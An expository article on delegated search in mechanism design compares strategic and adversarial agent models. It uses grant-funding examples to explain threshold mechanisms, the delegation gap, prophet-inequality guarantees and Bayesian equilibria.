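# Strategic versus adversarial agents in multi-agent delegation

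## The delegation problem and the two models of the agents

Delegated search is a problem in game theory and mechanism design, the field that studies how to write rules for participants who have their own aims. A principal wants the best solution it can get but cannot search for one itself, so it asks one or more agents to search and chooses among the solutions they bring back. Only the agents know what they found, and they may rank the solutions quite differently from the principal. To calculate how much the principal loses by delegating, an analyst has to assume how the agents behave. In the strategic model, each agent pursues its own interest, while in the adversarial model, each agent tries to leave the principal as badly off as it can. The adversarial model is cruder but much easier to solve, so using it saves work when it is safe to do so.

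*Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2024) illustrates the problem with a public committee that funds research. The committee has money for only one project, and several research groups may apply. It trusts its own ability to judge proposals but cannot come up with them itself, and each group has its own reasons for preferring one project to another.

The funding agency is the principal and the groups are the k agents. Each agent holds m elements, which are possible solutions of unknown value. Bechtel and Dughmi (2025), in a conference abstract also titled *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, compare an element to a rough idea for a proposal that the group has to investigate before anyone knows what it is worth. Investigating an element produces an outcome, which consists of a utility x for the principal and a utility y for the agent who holds the element. Different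 elements are statistically independent, but the x and y of a single element can be related in any way, including perfect opposition. Everyone knows the probabilities in advance, but only the agent who holds an element learns its outcome.

The definitions below use a small example. Group A has a safe project that is certain to work and is worth 6 to the agency and 3 to the group. It also has an ambitious idea that works out half the time. When it does, the project is worth 10 to the agency but only 1 to group A, and when it fails it is worth nothing to anyone. Group B has one idea, which also works out half the time and is then worth 7 to the agency and 1 to group B. The agency prefers to fund the ambitious project whenever the idea works out, but group A prefers the safe one.

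### The order of play

The principal moves first by committing to a mechanism, which consists of a set of permitted signals for each agent and a function that maps the k signals to either one outcome or a rejection of everything. The commitment is binding, so an agency that has announced a minimum value of 7 must reject a project worth 6 even when it receives nothing else and would prefer that project to nothing. If the groups expected the agency to relent, the minimum would not influence what they submit.

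Next, each agent examines its elements and sees its own outcomes. Bechtel and Dughmi's model simplifies the problem by assuming this costs nothing, so every agent examines everything it holds. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of search problems, once agents must pay to search, the principal is no longer guaranteed any fixed fraction of what it could have got by searching itself, except in a special case where each option has only two possible results.

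The agents then send their signals. They communicate only with the principal and cannot collude. The principal applies its function, provisionally accepts an outcome, and verifies it. If the outcome is real, the principal receives x, the agent who found it receives y, and every other agent receives zero. If the principal rejects, everyone receives zero.

Apart from the prize itself, the principal and the agents exchange no money, or at least none that depends on which outcome the principal accepts. Bechtel and Dughmi have in mind fixed-price contracts and settings where the law forbids such payments. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, give the example of a regulator who can approve or refuse a merger the companies propose but cannot pay them more for a structure that is better for the public. Paying for quality could bring the agents' interests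 closer to the principal's. Without such payments, the principal can influence the agents only through its choice of what to accept.

Verification stops agents from inventing outcomes. If the principal provisionally accepts an outcome that no agent observed, it discovers this and everyone gets zero; in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's version, the agent also suffers a penalty of 1. The assumption fits a principal that can adopt only what somebody has found, and the grant committee can easily satisfy it by convening a panel of experts to check the one proposal it favours. Without verification, an agent could win by describing an excellent project that does not exist, which would make every rule useless. Verification does not, however, stop agents from concealing outcomes. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), the principal can check the characteristics of the project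 the agent chose but never learns which other projects were available, so an agent can propose a project worth 6 and hide one worth 10.

### Equilibrium, with and without knowledge of the rivals

An agent's strategy specifies which signal it sends for each set of outcomes it might find. A set of strategies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) uses this concept for complete information, where every agent sees what all the others found.

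Suppose the agency invites one submission from each group and funds the best working project it receives. If both uncertain ideas have worked out and group A can see this, it knows its safe project would lose to group B's 7, so it submits the ambitious project and collects 1. If group B's idea has failed, group A submits the safe project and collects 3. The agency gets an average of 7.25 over the four equally likely cases.

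Research groups rarely see each other's drafts. When each agent knows its own outcomes but only the probabilities of the others', the corresponding equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its expected utility, averaged over everything the others might have found, by deviating. Group A's safe project now wins only if group B's idea has failed, so submitting it gives group A an expected 3 × ½ = 1.5, while the ambitious project is certain to win but gives only 1. Group A therefore submits the safe project every time, and the agency's average falls to 6.5. Bechtel and Dughmi's strategic model includes this private information, and they also assume that an indifferent agent does what is better for the principal.

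### Mechanisms and the measure of success

The grant call in that example is a single-proposal mechanism. The principal announces a set of acceptable outcomes for each agent. Each agent proposes one outcome, and the principal takes the acceptable proposal with the highest x, breaking ties in an order fixed in advance. In the example, the acceptable set was "anything that works", and the agency got 6.5 with private information.

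A threshold mechanism is a single-proposal mechanism that accepts only outcomes whose x reaches a set level. The level may differ between elements, but it is often the same for all of them. A threshold of 7 rules out group A's safe project. The agency then gets 10 half the time, 7 a quarter of the time and nothing the remaining quarter, for an average of 6.75. This is higher than 6.5, even though the agency must sometimes refuse an outcome worth 6. A threshold is also practical because the principal needs to assess only its own utility from a proposal, not the agent's.

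The benchmark is the first-best, the principal's expected utility if it could see every outcome and choose for itself. In the instance above, the agency would pick the 10 whenever it existed (half the time), otherwise the 7 (a quarter of the time), and otherwise the 6 (a quarter of the time), for an average of 8.25. The threshold of 7 secures an average of 6.75, about 82 per cent of the first-best.

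One instance proves little, since the principal wants a promise that holds whatever elements the agents turn out to hold. The delegation gap is that promise. For each instance, take the best ratio the principal can achieve; then take the smallest of these over all instances:

delegation gap = min over instances of max over mechanisms and equilibria of E[principal's utility] / E[first-best].

If the best achievable ratio were 0.82 in one instance, 0.6 in another and never lower than that, the gap would be 0.6. The name is unfortunate, because a larger "gap" is better for the principal. The Pandora's box survey uses the same term for the amount lost, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues state their multiplicative results as reciprocals, so their factor of 2 means a guarantee of one half. If a mechanism has several equilibria, the formula uses the one that is best for the principal, which is a generous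 choice. Hajiaghayi and colleagues instead use separate measures, the price of stability for the best equilibrium and the price of anarchy for the worst.

The minimum is taken over all instances, including those in which a single agent holds everything of value. Extra agents don't help in those instances, so the principal can guarantee only the one half available with one agent. Most of the interesting results therefore require some symmetry. An instance is agent-symmetric if all agents hold identically distributed sets of elements. For example, each group might have one safe idea and one risky idea, with the same odds and payoffs as every other group's. An instance is fully symmetric if every element has the same distribution. Groups A and B satisfy neither condition.

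### Is one proposal per agent enough?

A principal could ask each group for two proposals, a complete list of what it found, or summary statistics. The case for ignoring these possibilities starts from a lemma of Kleinberg and Kleinberg for a single agent. It shows that any mechanism can be replaced, with the same results, by a simpler rule under which the agent proposes one outcome and the principal accepts it if it is on a fixed list. The list contains every outcome that can result under the original mechanism when the agent responds to it as well as possible. The agent can still get whatever it got before by proposing it, but it cannot get anything better, because some signal would already have gotten it any outcome on the list under the original mechanism.

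Hajiaghayi and colleagues state a version for several agents. For any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, there is a single-proposal mechanism that leaves the principal at least as well off in all its equilibria, whatever the agents have found. In the proof, the new mechanism again accepts from each agent exactly those outcomes that the old one could have selected. Suppose the old mechanism would have chosen an outcome held by group A. If group B now won with something worse for the principal, group A could have proposed its old winner and beaten it, so the agents would not be in equilibrium. If group A itself wins with a different outcome, the argument is that group A could have had this outcome before but preferred the old one. It would switch only if indifferent, and an indifferent agent favours the principal.

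That last step can fail with several agents, because an outcome may have been open to group A only when group B made a particular report. Suppose the agency asks both groups to list everything they found. If group B reports a working project, the agency funds group A's ambitious project if there is one and group B's project otherwise. If group B reports a failure, the agency funds group A's safe project. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, since group A gains nothing by hiding the ambitious project and verification catches false claims. The agency averages 7.25, while no single-proposal mechanism with private information gets it more than 6.75.

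Under complete information, the ordinary grant call also reaches 7.25, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues tie their reduction to that setting when they discuss it. But complete information is not always sufficient. If group B's project is worth 4 to the agency instead of 7, the list-everything rule yields 6.5 and the best single-proposal mechanism yields 6, whether or not the groups can see each other's results. The proof assumes that under the old rules, too, an agent could win with any acceptable outcome that beat its rivals'. A rule that sets the standard for one group based on another group's report violates this assumption.

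Bechtel and Dughmi adopt the theorem for their private-information model to justify treating single-proposal mechanisms as the best of all deterministic ones (those that involve no lottery). Their guarantees do not depend on it. If a threshold mechanism secures 90 per cent of the first-best, it does so whatever other mechanisms might achieve. The theorem matters for results showing that the principal can do no better than some bound. With several strategic agents, it is safest to apply a bound proved for single-proposal mechanisms only to that class. The class is still the natural one to study, since most grant calls and tenders already work this way.

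### Strategic and adversarial agents

A strategic agent maximises its own expected utility, given the mechanism and the other agents' strategies. To predict its proposal, the analyst needs to know its utility y from each outcome and the probability that each proposal would win. That probability depends on the strategies of the other agents, who are making the same calculation. The prediction is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which can be laborious to find even in small cases.

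An adversarial agent minimises the principal's expected utility while keeping a positive probability of winning. The rest of the game is unchanged, except that Bechtel and Dughmi leave the y-values undefined. Under a single-proposal mechanism, the agent takes its acceptable outcomes, discards any that could never win whatever the other agents had found, and proposes the remaining one that is worst for the principal.

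Under the call that accepts any working project, an adversarial group A submits its safe project even when the ambitious one has worked out, because the safe project is worse for the agency and still wins if group B's idea has failed. The strategic group A did the same, but only because the safe project was worth 3 to it and the ambitious one 1. If those payoffs are swapped, a strategic group A submits the ambitious project whenever it can, and the agency gets its first-best of 8.25. The adversarial prediction stays at 6.5 because it doesn't depend on the group's payoffs.

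Without the clause about winning, agents would aim only to hurt the principal and would submit nothing useful. The principal would then get zero under every mechanism, and the analyst could not tell a good rule from a bad one. The clause lets the principal influence what agents submit. Once the agency sets its threshold at 7, for example, group A can stay in contention only by submitting the ambitious project, even though it would prefer to submit something worse.

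The requirement is still weak, because any positive probability of winning satisfies it. Suppose group B's idea worked out 999 times in 1,000. Under the call that accepts anything, an adversarial group A would still submit the safe project, because it wins in the one remaining case. A strategic group A with the original payoffs would submit the ambitious project, which gives it a certain 1, over the safe project, which gives it an expected 0.003. The adversarial model thus leaves out the ordinary competitive incentive to improve one's odds. Bechtel and Dughmi introduced the model to avoid the equilibrium analysis, and they show that a guarantee proved against adversarial agents also holds for strategic ones.

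### Where the model comes from

The economic theory of delegation without payments goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis and *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980). Holmström studied a single agent choosing a point on an interval, and asked how far the principal should restrict the choice. Armstrong and Vickers replaced the interval with a random, finite collection of projects that only the agent can see, which is the form the problem still takes, and looked for the optimal set of projects to permit. Because optimal sets can be intricate, Kleinberg and Kleinberg asked instead in 2018 how much a simple rule loses, and proved that with one agent a suitable threshold always secures at least half of the first-best. Their proof uses prophet inequalities, which are results about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must decide on the spot when to stop. Hajiaghayi and colleagues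 extended the model to several agents in 2023 and examined how the answer changes with what the agents know about one another. Bechtel and Dughmi studied that strategic model alongside the adversarial one in 2024, and presented a short version at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, in 2025. Among the questions they left open there is whether a principal willing to use lotteries could secure a larger share.

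## Choosing how hostile to assume the agents are

The strategic and adversarial models are two points on a longer scale of assumed hostility. At the mild end, the analyst knows what every agent wants and assumes that agents break ties in the principal's favour. At the harsh end, the agents would rather ruin the search than win. A harsher assumption usually requires less knowledge of the agents and covers more of them, but it guarantees the principal less.

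An example with just one research group shows how much the assumption matters. The group has four projects that are certain to work, worth 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the funding agency and 5, 5, 4.8 and 1 to the group. The agency has announced that it will fund any working project the group proposes.

| Assumption about the group | What the analyst must know about it | Agency gets |
|---|---|---|
| Does what is best for itself, with ties going the agency's way | Its utility from each project | 10 |
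| Does what is best for itself, with ties going against the agency | Its utility from each project | 7 |
| Does the worst for the agency among replies within 0.5 of its own best | Its approximate utilities and the size of the error | 4 |
| Could have any utilities, and the promise must hold for all of them | That it gains something by winning | 1 |
| Adversarial | That it wants to keep a chance of winning | 1 |
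| Would rather destroy value than win | Nothing | 0 |

These figures hold the agency's rule fixed. If the agency knew these four projects existed, it would accept only the one worth 10, and every group except the destructive one would propose it. The agency usually doesn't know which projects will work, and a rule that strict could leave it with nothing.

### When the analyst knows what the agents want

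The delegation gap makes the mildest assumption, which is that the agents' utilities are known and that the agents play the equilibrium best for the principal. The result applies only if the analyst has the utilities right and the agents do settle on that equilibrium.

That last condition is easy to meet with one agent. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) deals with games in which a leader commits to a policy and followers respond, as in delegation. A lone follower gets the same utility from all its best replies, so it loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. Several followers may have several equilibria that give them different utilities. The equilibrium the leader prefers may even be worse for some followers than another equilibrium and no better for the rest, in which case the leader has little reason to expect it. In that paper, the leader therefore plans for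 the worst equilibrium.

The equilibrium that is best for the principal is still the right assumption for proving an impossibility result. If no rule secures more than half of the first-best when the agents play that equilibrium, no rule will do so when they play another.

Planning for the worst equilibrium takes the same information but more work, because the analyst has to find every equilibrium or at least a lower bound on the value of the worst one. It makes most sense when the agents know each other or have had time to find an arrangement that suits them. It also shows how much a small change in a rule can matter. If the agency in the example accepts anything worth 7 or more, the group is indifferent between the projects worth 10 and 7, so the agency can count on only 7. If it raises the minimum to 7.01, it can count on 10.

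Both assumptions require agents to optimise exactly. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) instead lets the follower choose any reply whose utility is within δ of its best, since real followers have limited reasoning and observations. The leader plans for whichever of these replies is worst for the leader. With δ = 0.5, the group might propose the project worth 4, because this lowers the group's utility by only 0.2. Larger values of δ allow the choices in the rest of the table. If δ is above 4, the group might propose the project worth 1, and if δ is above 5, it might propose nothing.

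The same allowance also covers the analyst's errors in estimating y. If each estimate is off by at most 0.25, the group's true best reply will appear at most 0.5 worse than the reply the analyst estimates to be best, so δ = 0.5 includes it. This is a sensible assumption for an agency that has learned from earlier calls roughly what applicants want.

A leader can also protect itself by making the reply it wants better for the follower than any other by a wide margin. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, the inducibility gap is the largest such margin the leader can guarantee, whichever action it wants the follower to choose. A principal who cannot pay for quality can widen the margin only by refusing some options. If the agency refuses the projects worth 7 and 4, the group's next-best option gives it 4 units less than the project worth 10, and an error of 0.5 no longer harms the agency.

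### When the analyst does not know

Often nobody has a usable estimate of y. A regulator may be able to predict how a merger would affect consumers without knowing which version of it the companies' managers prefer. A grant call may stay in force for years and attract applicants who did not exist when the agency wrote it. In such cases the principal wants a rule that works whatever the agents turn out to want.

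*Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) calls such rules agent-agnostic. A rule is agent-agnostic with factor α if the principal gets at least α times the first-best for every distribution of the agent's utilities, including those in which y depends on x. To find such a rule, the analyst needs the distribution of x but not of y.

In a related approach from economics, Alexander Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) considers a principal who hands over many decisions at once to an agent with unknown preferences, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome for the principal. For example, a school may not know whether a teacher is lenient or strict. If it fixes the number of students who get each grade, leniency no longer matters, and the teacher can only rank the students. Every type of teacher then behaves as if it shared the school's preferences, which is the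 alignment in the title. This solution requires several decisions that can be ranked against each other, and a teacher who prefers to give the better grade to the better student. A principal who wants one project and knows nothing about y meets neither condition.

### The most that one agent can promise

With one agent, the best guarantee available to such a principal is exactly one half. The upper limit comes from an agent with two elements. One is worth 1 to the principal for certain. The other is a long shot, worth 1/ε with probability ε and otherwise worth nothing, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the long shot is worth 100 one time in a hundred. A principal who could see both outcomes would take the long shot when it came off and the sure element otherwise, for an expected

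ε × (1/ε) + (1 − ε) × 1 = 2 − ε.

Now let the agent get 1 from the sure element and a smaller positive amount, η, from the long shot. If the principal will accept the sure element, the agent always proposes it, and the principal gets 1. If the principal refuses the sure element, the agent proposes the long shot whenever it succeeds, and the principal gets ε × (1/ε) = 1 in expectation. No other set of acceptable outcomes does better. The ratio to the first-best is 1/(2 − ε), which is about 0.503 when ε is 0.01 and tends to one half as ε shrinks.

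Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation*, trace this construction to earlier work by Bechtel and Dughmi, and point out that the limit holds even if the principal knows the agent's utilities and can verify them. Knowing y lets the principal predict exactly what the agent will do, but the principal still loses half of the first-best here because it has no way to get both the long shot when it succeeds and the sure element when it doesn't.

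A lottery sometimes helps. The principal could promise to accept the long shot for certain but the sure element only with probability η. When the long shot succeeds, both proposals are then worth η to the agent, who does what the principal prefers. The principal's expected utility rises to 1 + (1 − ε)η, which is close to the first-best if η is 0.9, but the lottery adds almost nothing if η is close to zero. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) shows that with one agent, lotteries help in some instances but leave the worst case at one half.

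Kleinberg and Kleinberg reach the same limit with an agent who makes n independent draws from a single distribution, so the difference between the two elements is not the source of the trouble. Almost every draw is ordinary and worth about 1 to the principal. With probability 1/(nH) a draw is exceptional and worth about H, where H is large, and the agent prefers any ordinary draw to any exceptional one. The first-best is about 2, since an exceptional draw turns up with a probability of about 1/H. The principal could accept only a fraction p of the ordinary draws, so that the agent sometimes has none of those to offer. The principal then gets about 1 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is never more than 1 + 1/n. With many draws, this is about half the first-best.

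### Why half is always available

Kleinberg and Kleinberg secure this half by setting the threshold, θ, so that the agent's best outcome for the principal reaches it with probability one half. The principal's expected utility then has two parts.

Half the time, at least one outcome reaches θ. The agent proposes one that does, and the principal gets at least θ. This contributes ½θ.

The principal may also get some excess above θ. Take any element i, with value xᵢ. If it is the only one to reach the threshold, the agent has no alternative to proposing it, and the principal receives the whole excess, xᵢ − θ. The chance that all the other elements fall short is at least one half, because the chance that every element falls short, i included, is already one half. This chance does not depend on xᵢ, since the elements are independent. Writing (xᵢ − θ)⁺ for the excess when there is one and zero otherwise,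 element i contributes at least ½E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]. Adding everything up,

E[principal's utility] ≥ ½ (θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]).

The best outcome is never worth more than θ plus the sum of all the excesses, so the expression in brackets is at least the first-best, and the principal gets at least half of the first-best. If some values have positive probability, there may be no θ that the best outcome reaches with probability exactly one half. In that case, at least one of two rules still guarantees the principal half of the first-best, either accepting outcomes worth θ or more or accepting only those worth strictly more than θ.

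This proof doesn't use y. It requires only that the agent propose an acceptable outcome whenever it has one, so the agent's reasons for choosing among acceptable outcomes make no difference.

The rule that guarantees half of the first-best is not always the best rule. Taken alone, Group A from the earlier grant call has a safe project worth 6 to the agency and an ambitious one worth 10 that works half the time, so the first-best is 8. A threshold of 8 meets Kleinberg and Kleinberg's condition and guarantees 5. A threshold of 6 guarantees at least 6, again whatever the group wants.

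Two rules with the same guarantee can also perform very differently when the agent is less hostile than assumed. In the instance with the long shot, accepting both elements and accepting only the long shot each guarantee the principal 1. If the agent shares the principal's tastes, accepting both yields 2 − ε, while accepting only the long shot still yields 1. Worst-case analysis gives no reason to prefer either rule, so even a principal who insists on a guarantee should use its beliefs about the agent to choose between rules with the same guarantee.

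### The link to prophet inequalities

The proof is a translation of an older one about prophet inequalities, in which a gambler is offered random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot. The gambler knows the prizes' distributions in advance and competes with a prophet, who foresees all the prizes and takes the largest. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that if the gambler takes the first prize above a suitable fixed threshold, the gambler's expected prize is at least half the prophet's.

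The agent's problem becomes the gambler's if the gambler sees the agent's elements in order from the highest y to the lowest. The gambler stops at the first element that reaches the threshold. An agent facing the same threshold proposes the acceptable outcome with the highest y, which is the same element. The principal can therefore secure any fraction that the gambler can secure with a fixed threshold.

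In many versions of the gambling problem, the order of the prizes is fixed before anyone knows their values. An agent's preferences, however, may depend on the values. If the agent dislikes whatever the principal likes, the prizes arrive from smallest to largest, so the order depends on every value drawn. The gambler then needs a rule that works against an almighty adversary, who chooses the order after seeing all the values and any coin flips the gambler will use. Samuel-Cahn's threshold works against this adversary. In their 2020 paper, Bechtel and Dughmi proved more generally that any rule that fixes in advance what is acceptable, takes whatever qualifies as it arrives, and secures a fraction α against the almighty adversary gives the principal a delegation rule with the same α.

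Gamblers often do better by lowering their standards as the prizes run out. A principal who sees only x cannot do this, because it can't tell how early in the agent's ranking a proposal came. If it also sees y, it can require a higher x when y is high. Kleinberg and Kleinberg compared the two approaches when x and y are independent, no single value of either has positive probability, and all the draws come from the same distribution. A threshold on x alone then secures 1 − 1/e of the first-best, or about 63 per cent, and a threshold that rises with y secures a share that approaches 74.5 per cent as the number of draws grows. The improvement to 63 per cent comes from independence, which makes the agent's favourite acceptable outcome a random one from the principal's point of view. An agent with correlated tastes can systematically favour the acceptable outcomes that are worst for the principal.

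The analyst can therefore use evidence that the agents' tastes are unrelated to the principal's, even without knowing what those tastes are. A recruitment agency that favours candidates who live nearby is much less of a problem than one that favours candidates no other client would hire.

### An adversary is one of the possible agents

With one agent, a guarantee that holds for all agent utilities is equivalent to a guarantee against an adversary. Whatever set of outcomes the principal accepts, an agent who gains by winning proposes one of the acceptable outcomes it has found, so the principal gets at least the smallest x among them. An adversarial agent gives the principal exactly that smallest x, because with no rivals any acceptable proposal is certain to win.

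A strategic agent can behave exactly like the adversary. Suppose its utility is y = 1/(1 + x), which is always positive and falls as x rises. This agent wants to win and prefers the acceptable outcome that is worst for the principal, so it always makes the adversary's proposal. A rule that secures 50 per cent against every y must therefore secure 50 per cent against the adversary, and the converse also holds. Bechtel and Dughmi used a similar agent, whose x and y always sum to the same constant, to argue that their proof needed an adversary as strong as the almighty adversary.

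Adversarial behaviour doesn't require malice. A contractor's profit can be whatever the client fails to get, as when a builder on a fixed price saves money by using poorer materials. With several agents, opposed interests don't always lead to adversarial behaviour, because an agent's favourite proposal may seldom win. In that case, an agent whose utility y falls only gently as the principal's utility x rises would not behave as an adversary.

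Before November 2026, the guarantee of one half applied only when the principal wanted a single solution. If the agency could fund several projects under a matroid constraint, such as "at most two projects" or "at most one in each field", the best general guarantee was one quarter. Abdi and colleagues raised it to one half for any agent whose utility from every project is positive. The agent's utilities may depend in any way on the principal's and on one another.

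The method sometimes requires the principal to reject combinations that it is allowed to take. In one example, the principal may take any two of three items. Two are safe, each worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent. The third is worth 12 to the principal with probability one quarter, otherwise nothing, and gives the agent 1. If the principal accepts any two items, the agent proposes both safe ones, and the principal gets 2. If the principal accepts at most one safe item and reserves the other place for the risky one, the agent adds the risky item whenever it is worth 12, because the agent gains 1 by doing so. The principal's expected utility doubles to 4, against a first-best of 4.75. The principal can set this rule using only the distributions of its own values, without knowing that the agent prefers the safe items.

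### What the harsh assumptions still take for granted

A principal who plans for every possible agent must still know how likely outcomes of different values are. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, note that with a single agent no rule secures any fixed fraction of the first-best unless it uses the distributions. Suppose the principal fixes a rule in advance and outcomes can be worth 1 or 1,000. If the rule rejects either value, the principal gets nothing when the agent has only an outcome of that value. If it accepts both, an agent who has one of each and prefers the smaller will propose it, and the principal gets a thousandth of the first-best. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number makes this fraction as small as one likes. An agent-agnostic rule thus protects the agency from misjudging the applicants, but not from misjudging how good the available projects are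 likely to be.

The agent must also gain something by winning. Abdi and colleagues give the example of a single item worth 1 to the principal and 0 to the agent. The agent does equally well by proposing the item or proposing nothing, so if it breaks ties against the principal, no rule can guarantee the principal anything. An agent that would rather destroy value than win is worse, because it withholds good outcomes even when proposing them would benefit it. Assuming such an agent cannot help the analyst choose a rule, but it can be realistic, for example when a competitor of the principal secretly controls the agent. The right response in that case is to find another agent. If the agent is merely indifferent, a fixed fee for any accepted proposal solves the problem. The fee does not depend on which outcome the principal accepts, so it does not violate the ban on paying for quality.

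Search costs can lead a willing agent to offer nothing. Bechtel and colleagues illustrate this with elements that are rarely valuable to either side. With a hundred such elements, each costs 0.1 to examine, is worth 100 to the principal with probability 1/100, and is independently worth 100 to the agent with probability 1/100. If the principal accepts only outcomes worth 100 to it, the agent expects 100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.01 from examining an element, a tenth of the cost, so the agent doesn't look. To get any search, the principal may have to accept outcomes worthless to it. Bechtel and colleagues construct instances with n elements in which the principal's share of the first-best falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

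The harsh assumptions are therefore less cautious than they look when agents bear their own search costs, because the adversary in the model already has its outcomes and always offers one. The principal still has to estimate y, at least well enough to know whether searching will seem worthwhile to the agent. Bechtel and colleagues also found that the principal regains a constant fraction of the first-best if it can decide in advance how to split the cost of examining each element with the agent.

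### Mixed populations

Real groups of agents are rarely all of one kind. Research on outsourced computing addresses this most directly, because a project that sends work to strangers over the internet will attract some who are honest, some who want the reward for the least effort, and a few who want to cause damage. The BAR model, which Aiyer and colleagues introduced in 2005, divides participants into Byzantine ones, who may do anything, altruistic ones, who follow instructions, and rational ones, who follow their own interests. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro divided workers similarly in 2010 for a master computer that gives the same task to several of them. The master has probabilities for each type but does not know which workers are malicious.

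If the proof of a guarantee for delegated search assumes only that agents with acceptable outcomes propose one of them, the guarantee holds for any mixture of strategic and adversarial agents, because both kinds do this whenever they might win. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate the proportions, though good estimates may allow a stronger guarantee.

How much harm destructive agents do depends on the details of the rules. Suppose five research groups each have an even chance of finding a project worth 10. If all of them submit what they find, the agency expects about 9.7. If two stay silent out of spite, it expects 8.75. But a spiteful group could instead claim an excellent project that does not exist. The agency verifies only the proposal it provisionally accepts, so one such claim is enough to leave it with nothing, however many honest groups took part. An adversarial agent never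 does this, because a false claim cannot win. An agency that suspects sabotage should therefore reserve the right to check the next proposal in its ranking when one fails, and should plan for one extra check per saboteur.

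## Working out what self-interested agents will propose

An analyst who knows what the agents want still has to work out what they will propose. This is easy when the agents can see each other's results and hard when they can't. Two new research groups, C and D, illustrate both cases. Each has a modest project and an ambitious one, and each of the four projects has an independent 50% chance of success.

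| Project | Worth to the agency | Worth to the group |
|---|---|---|
| C's modest project | 6 | 3 |
| C's ambitious project | 10 | 2 |
| D's modest project | 5 | 5 |
| D's ambitious project | 9 | 2 |

The agency invites one proposal from each group and funds the best working project it receives. Its first-best is 8.31.

### When the agents see each other's results

As with groups A and B, a group that can see its rival's results proposes the project the agency prefers only when it has to. If both of C's projects have worked out, C proposes the modest one unless D's ambitious project has worked out too.

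Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let X₁ be the most valuable outcome for the principal that any agent holds, and let X₂ be the best outcome held by the second-strongest agent. In every Nash equilibrium, the principal gets at least X₂. If it also sets a threshold τ, it gets at least τ whenever only the strongest agent can reach the threshold. The principal's expected utility is therefore at least

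E[X₂ when X₂ ≥ τ] + τ × Pr[X₁ ≥ τ > X₂].

The threshold stands in for a missing rival, much as a reserve price does in an auction with only one serious bidder.

The proof allows for agents who randomise. Suppose two or more agents each expected to gain something. Of all the proposals these agents make with positive probability, the one that is worst for the principal would lose to everything the others might propose. It would never win, so the agent making it would do better to drop it. This contradiction means that only one agent can expect to gain anything. If a rival held an outcome that was better for the principal than something the winner might propose, the rival could gain by proposing it. Everything the winner might propose is therefore at least as good for the principal as any outcome a rival holds.

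The same argument shows that the analyst need not choose between the best and the worst equilibrium here. Each of the winner's possible proposals is certain to win, so the winner chooses the one it likes most. The principal gets the same utility in every equilibrium, provided that a winner who likes two outcomes equally proposes the one the principal prefers. To find this utility, the analyst compares the agents' best acceptable outcomes and then looks up the winner's favourite among those that beat the runner-up. For groups C and D, the agency averages 7.56.

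The result requires the principal to break ties by a fixed order. Suppose two groups each have one project worth 5 to the agency and 10 to the group, and another worth 9 to the agency and 1 to the group. If the agency breaks ties by tossing a coin, both groups can propose the project worth 5 to the agency. Each then expects 10 × ½ = 5, while switching to the other project would win for certain but yield only 1. If the agency instead announces that one group wins all ties, the other group would get nothing by proposing the project worth 5 to the agency, so it proposes the one worth 9. The favoured group then has to do the same to win, and the agency gets 9.

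The benefit of this competition depends on how close the second-strongest agent is to the strongest. For identical agents and outcomes worth between 0 and 1, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that X₂ falls short of X₁ by at most ½ on average with two agents. This limit drops towards 1/e, about 0.37, as the number of agents grows. In the worst case, each of the k agents has something worth 1 with probability 1/k and otherwise has nothing of value, so often only one agent has anything good. The shortfall is much smaller when values are spread evenly. If two agents each hold 50 elements with values uniform between 0 and 1, the first-best is 0.990 and X₂ averages 0.971.

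### When each agent sees only its own results

With private information, an agent chooses the outcome ω that maximises

y(ω) × Pr[ω wins].

Under a single-proposal mechanism, the probability that a proposal ω wins depends only on its value to the principal, apart from ties. All an agent needs to know about its rivals is therefore a single curve, which gives the probability that a proposal worth x to the principal wins. The agent can then multiply each proposal's probability of winning by its own payoff if that proposal wins, and choose the proposal with the highest result. But the curve depends on what the rivals propose, and each rival chooses using its own curve, which depends on the first agent's strategy. The analyst has to find strategies and curves that are all consistent with each other.

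Groups C and D show how this can go wrong. Each has a choice only when both of its projects have succeeded. Suppose the analyst starts by guessing that D proposes its ambitious project whenever it can.

- D then submits a project worth 9 half the time. C's modest project is worth 3 × ½ = 1.5 to C, less than the certain 2 from the ambitious one, so C proposes its ambitious project.
- C now submits a project worth 10 half the time, which makes D's ambitious project worth only 2 × ½ = 1 to D. D's modest project wins when C has nothing, a quarter of the time, and is worth 5 × ¼ = 1.25. D switches to it.
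- D now submits its ambitious project only when it has nothing else, a quarter of the time. C's modest project is worth 3 × ¾ = 2.25 to C, so C switches to it.
- D's ambitious project is now worth 2 × ¾ = 1.5 to D, so D goes back to it, and the analyst is back at the initial guess.

In the only equilibrium, both groups randomise when they have a choice. C proposes its ambitious project half the time, and D proposes its own a third of the time. C's modest project then wins with probability ⅔ and has an expected value of 2 to C, the same as its ambitious one. Each of D's projects has an expected value of 1.25 to D. The agency gets 7.65 on average.

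Under the usual convention, an indifferent agent always does what is better for the principal. Both groups would then propose their ambitious projects every time, and this equilibrium would disappear. Hajiaghayi and colleagues use a narrower convention, which preserves the equilibrium. Their convention rules out a proposal only if the agent holds another outcome that is at least as good for both sides and better for one of them.

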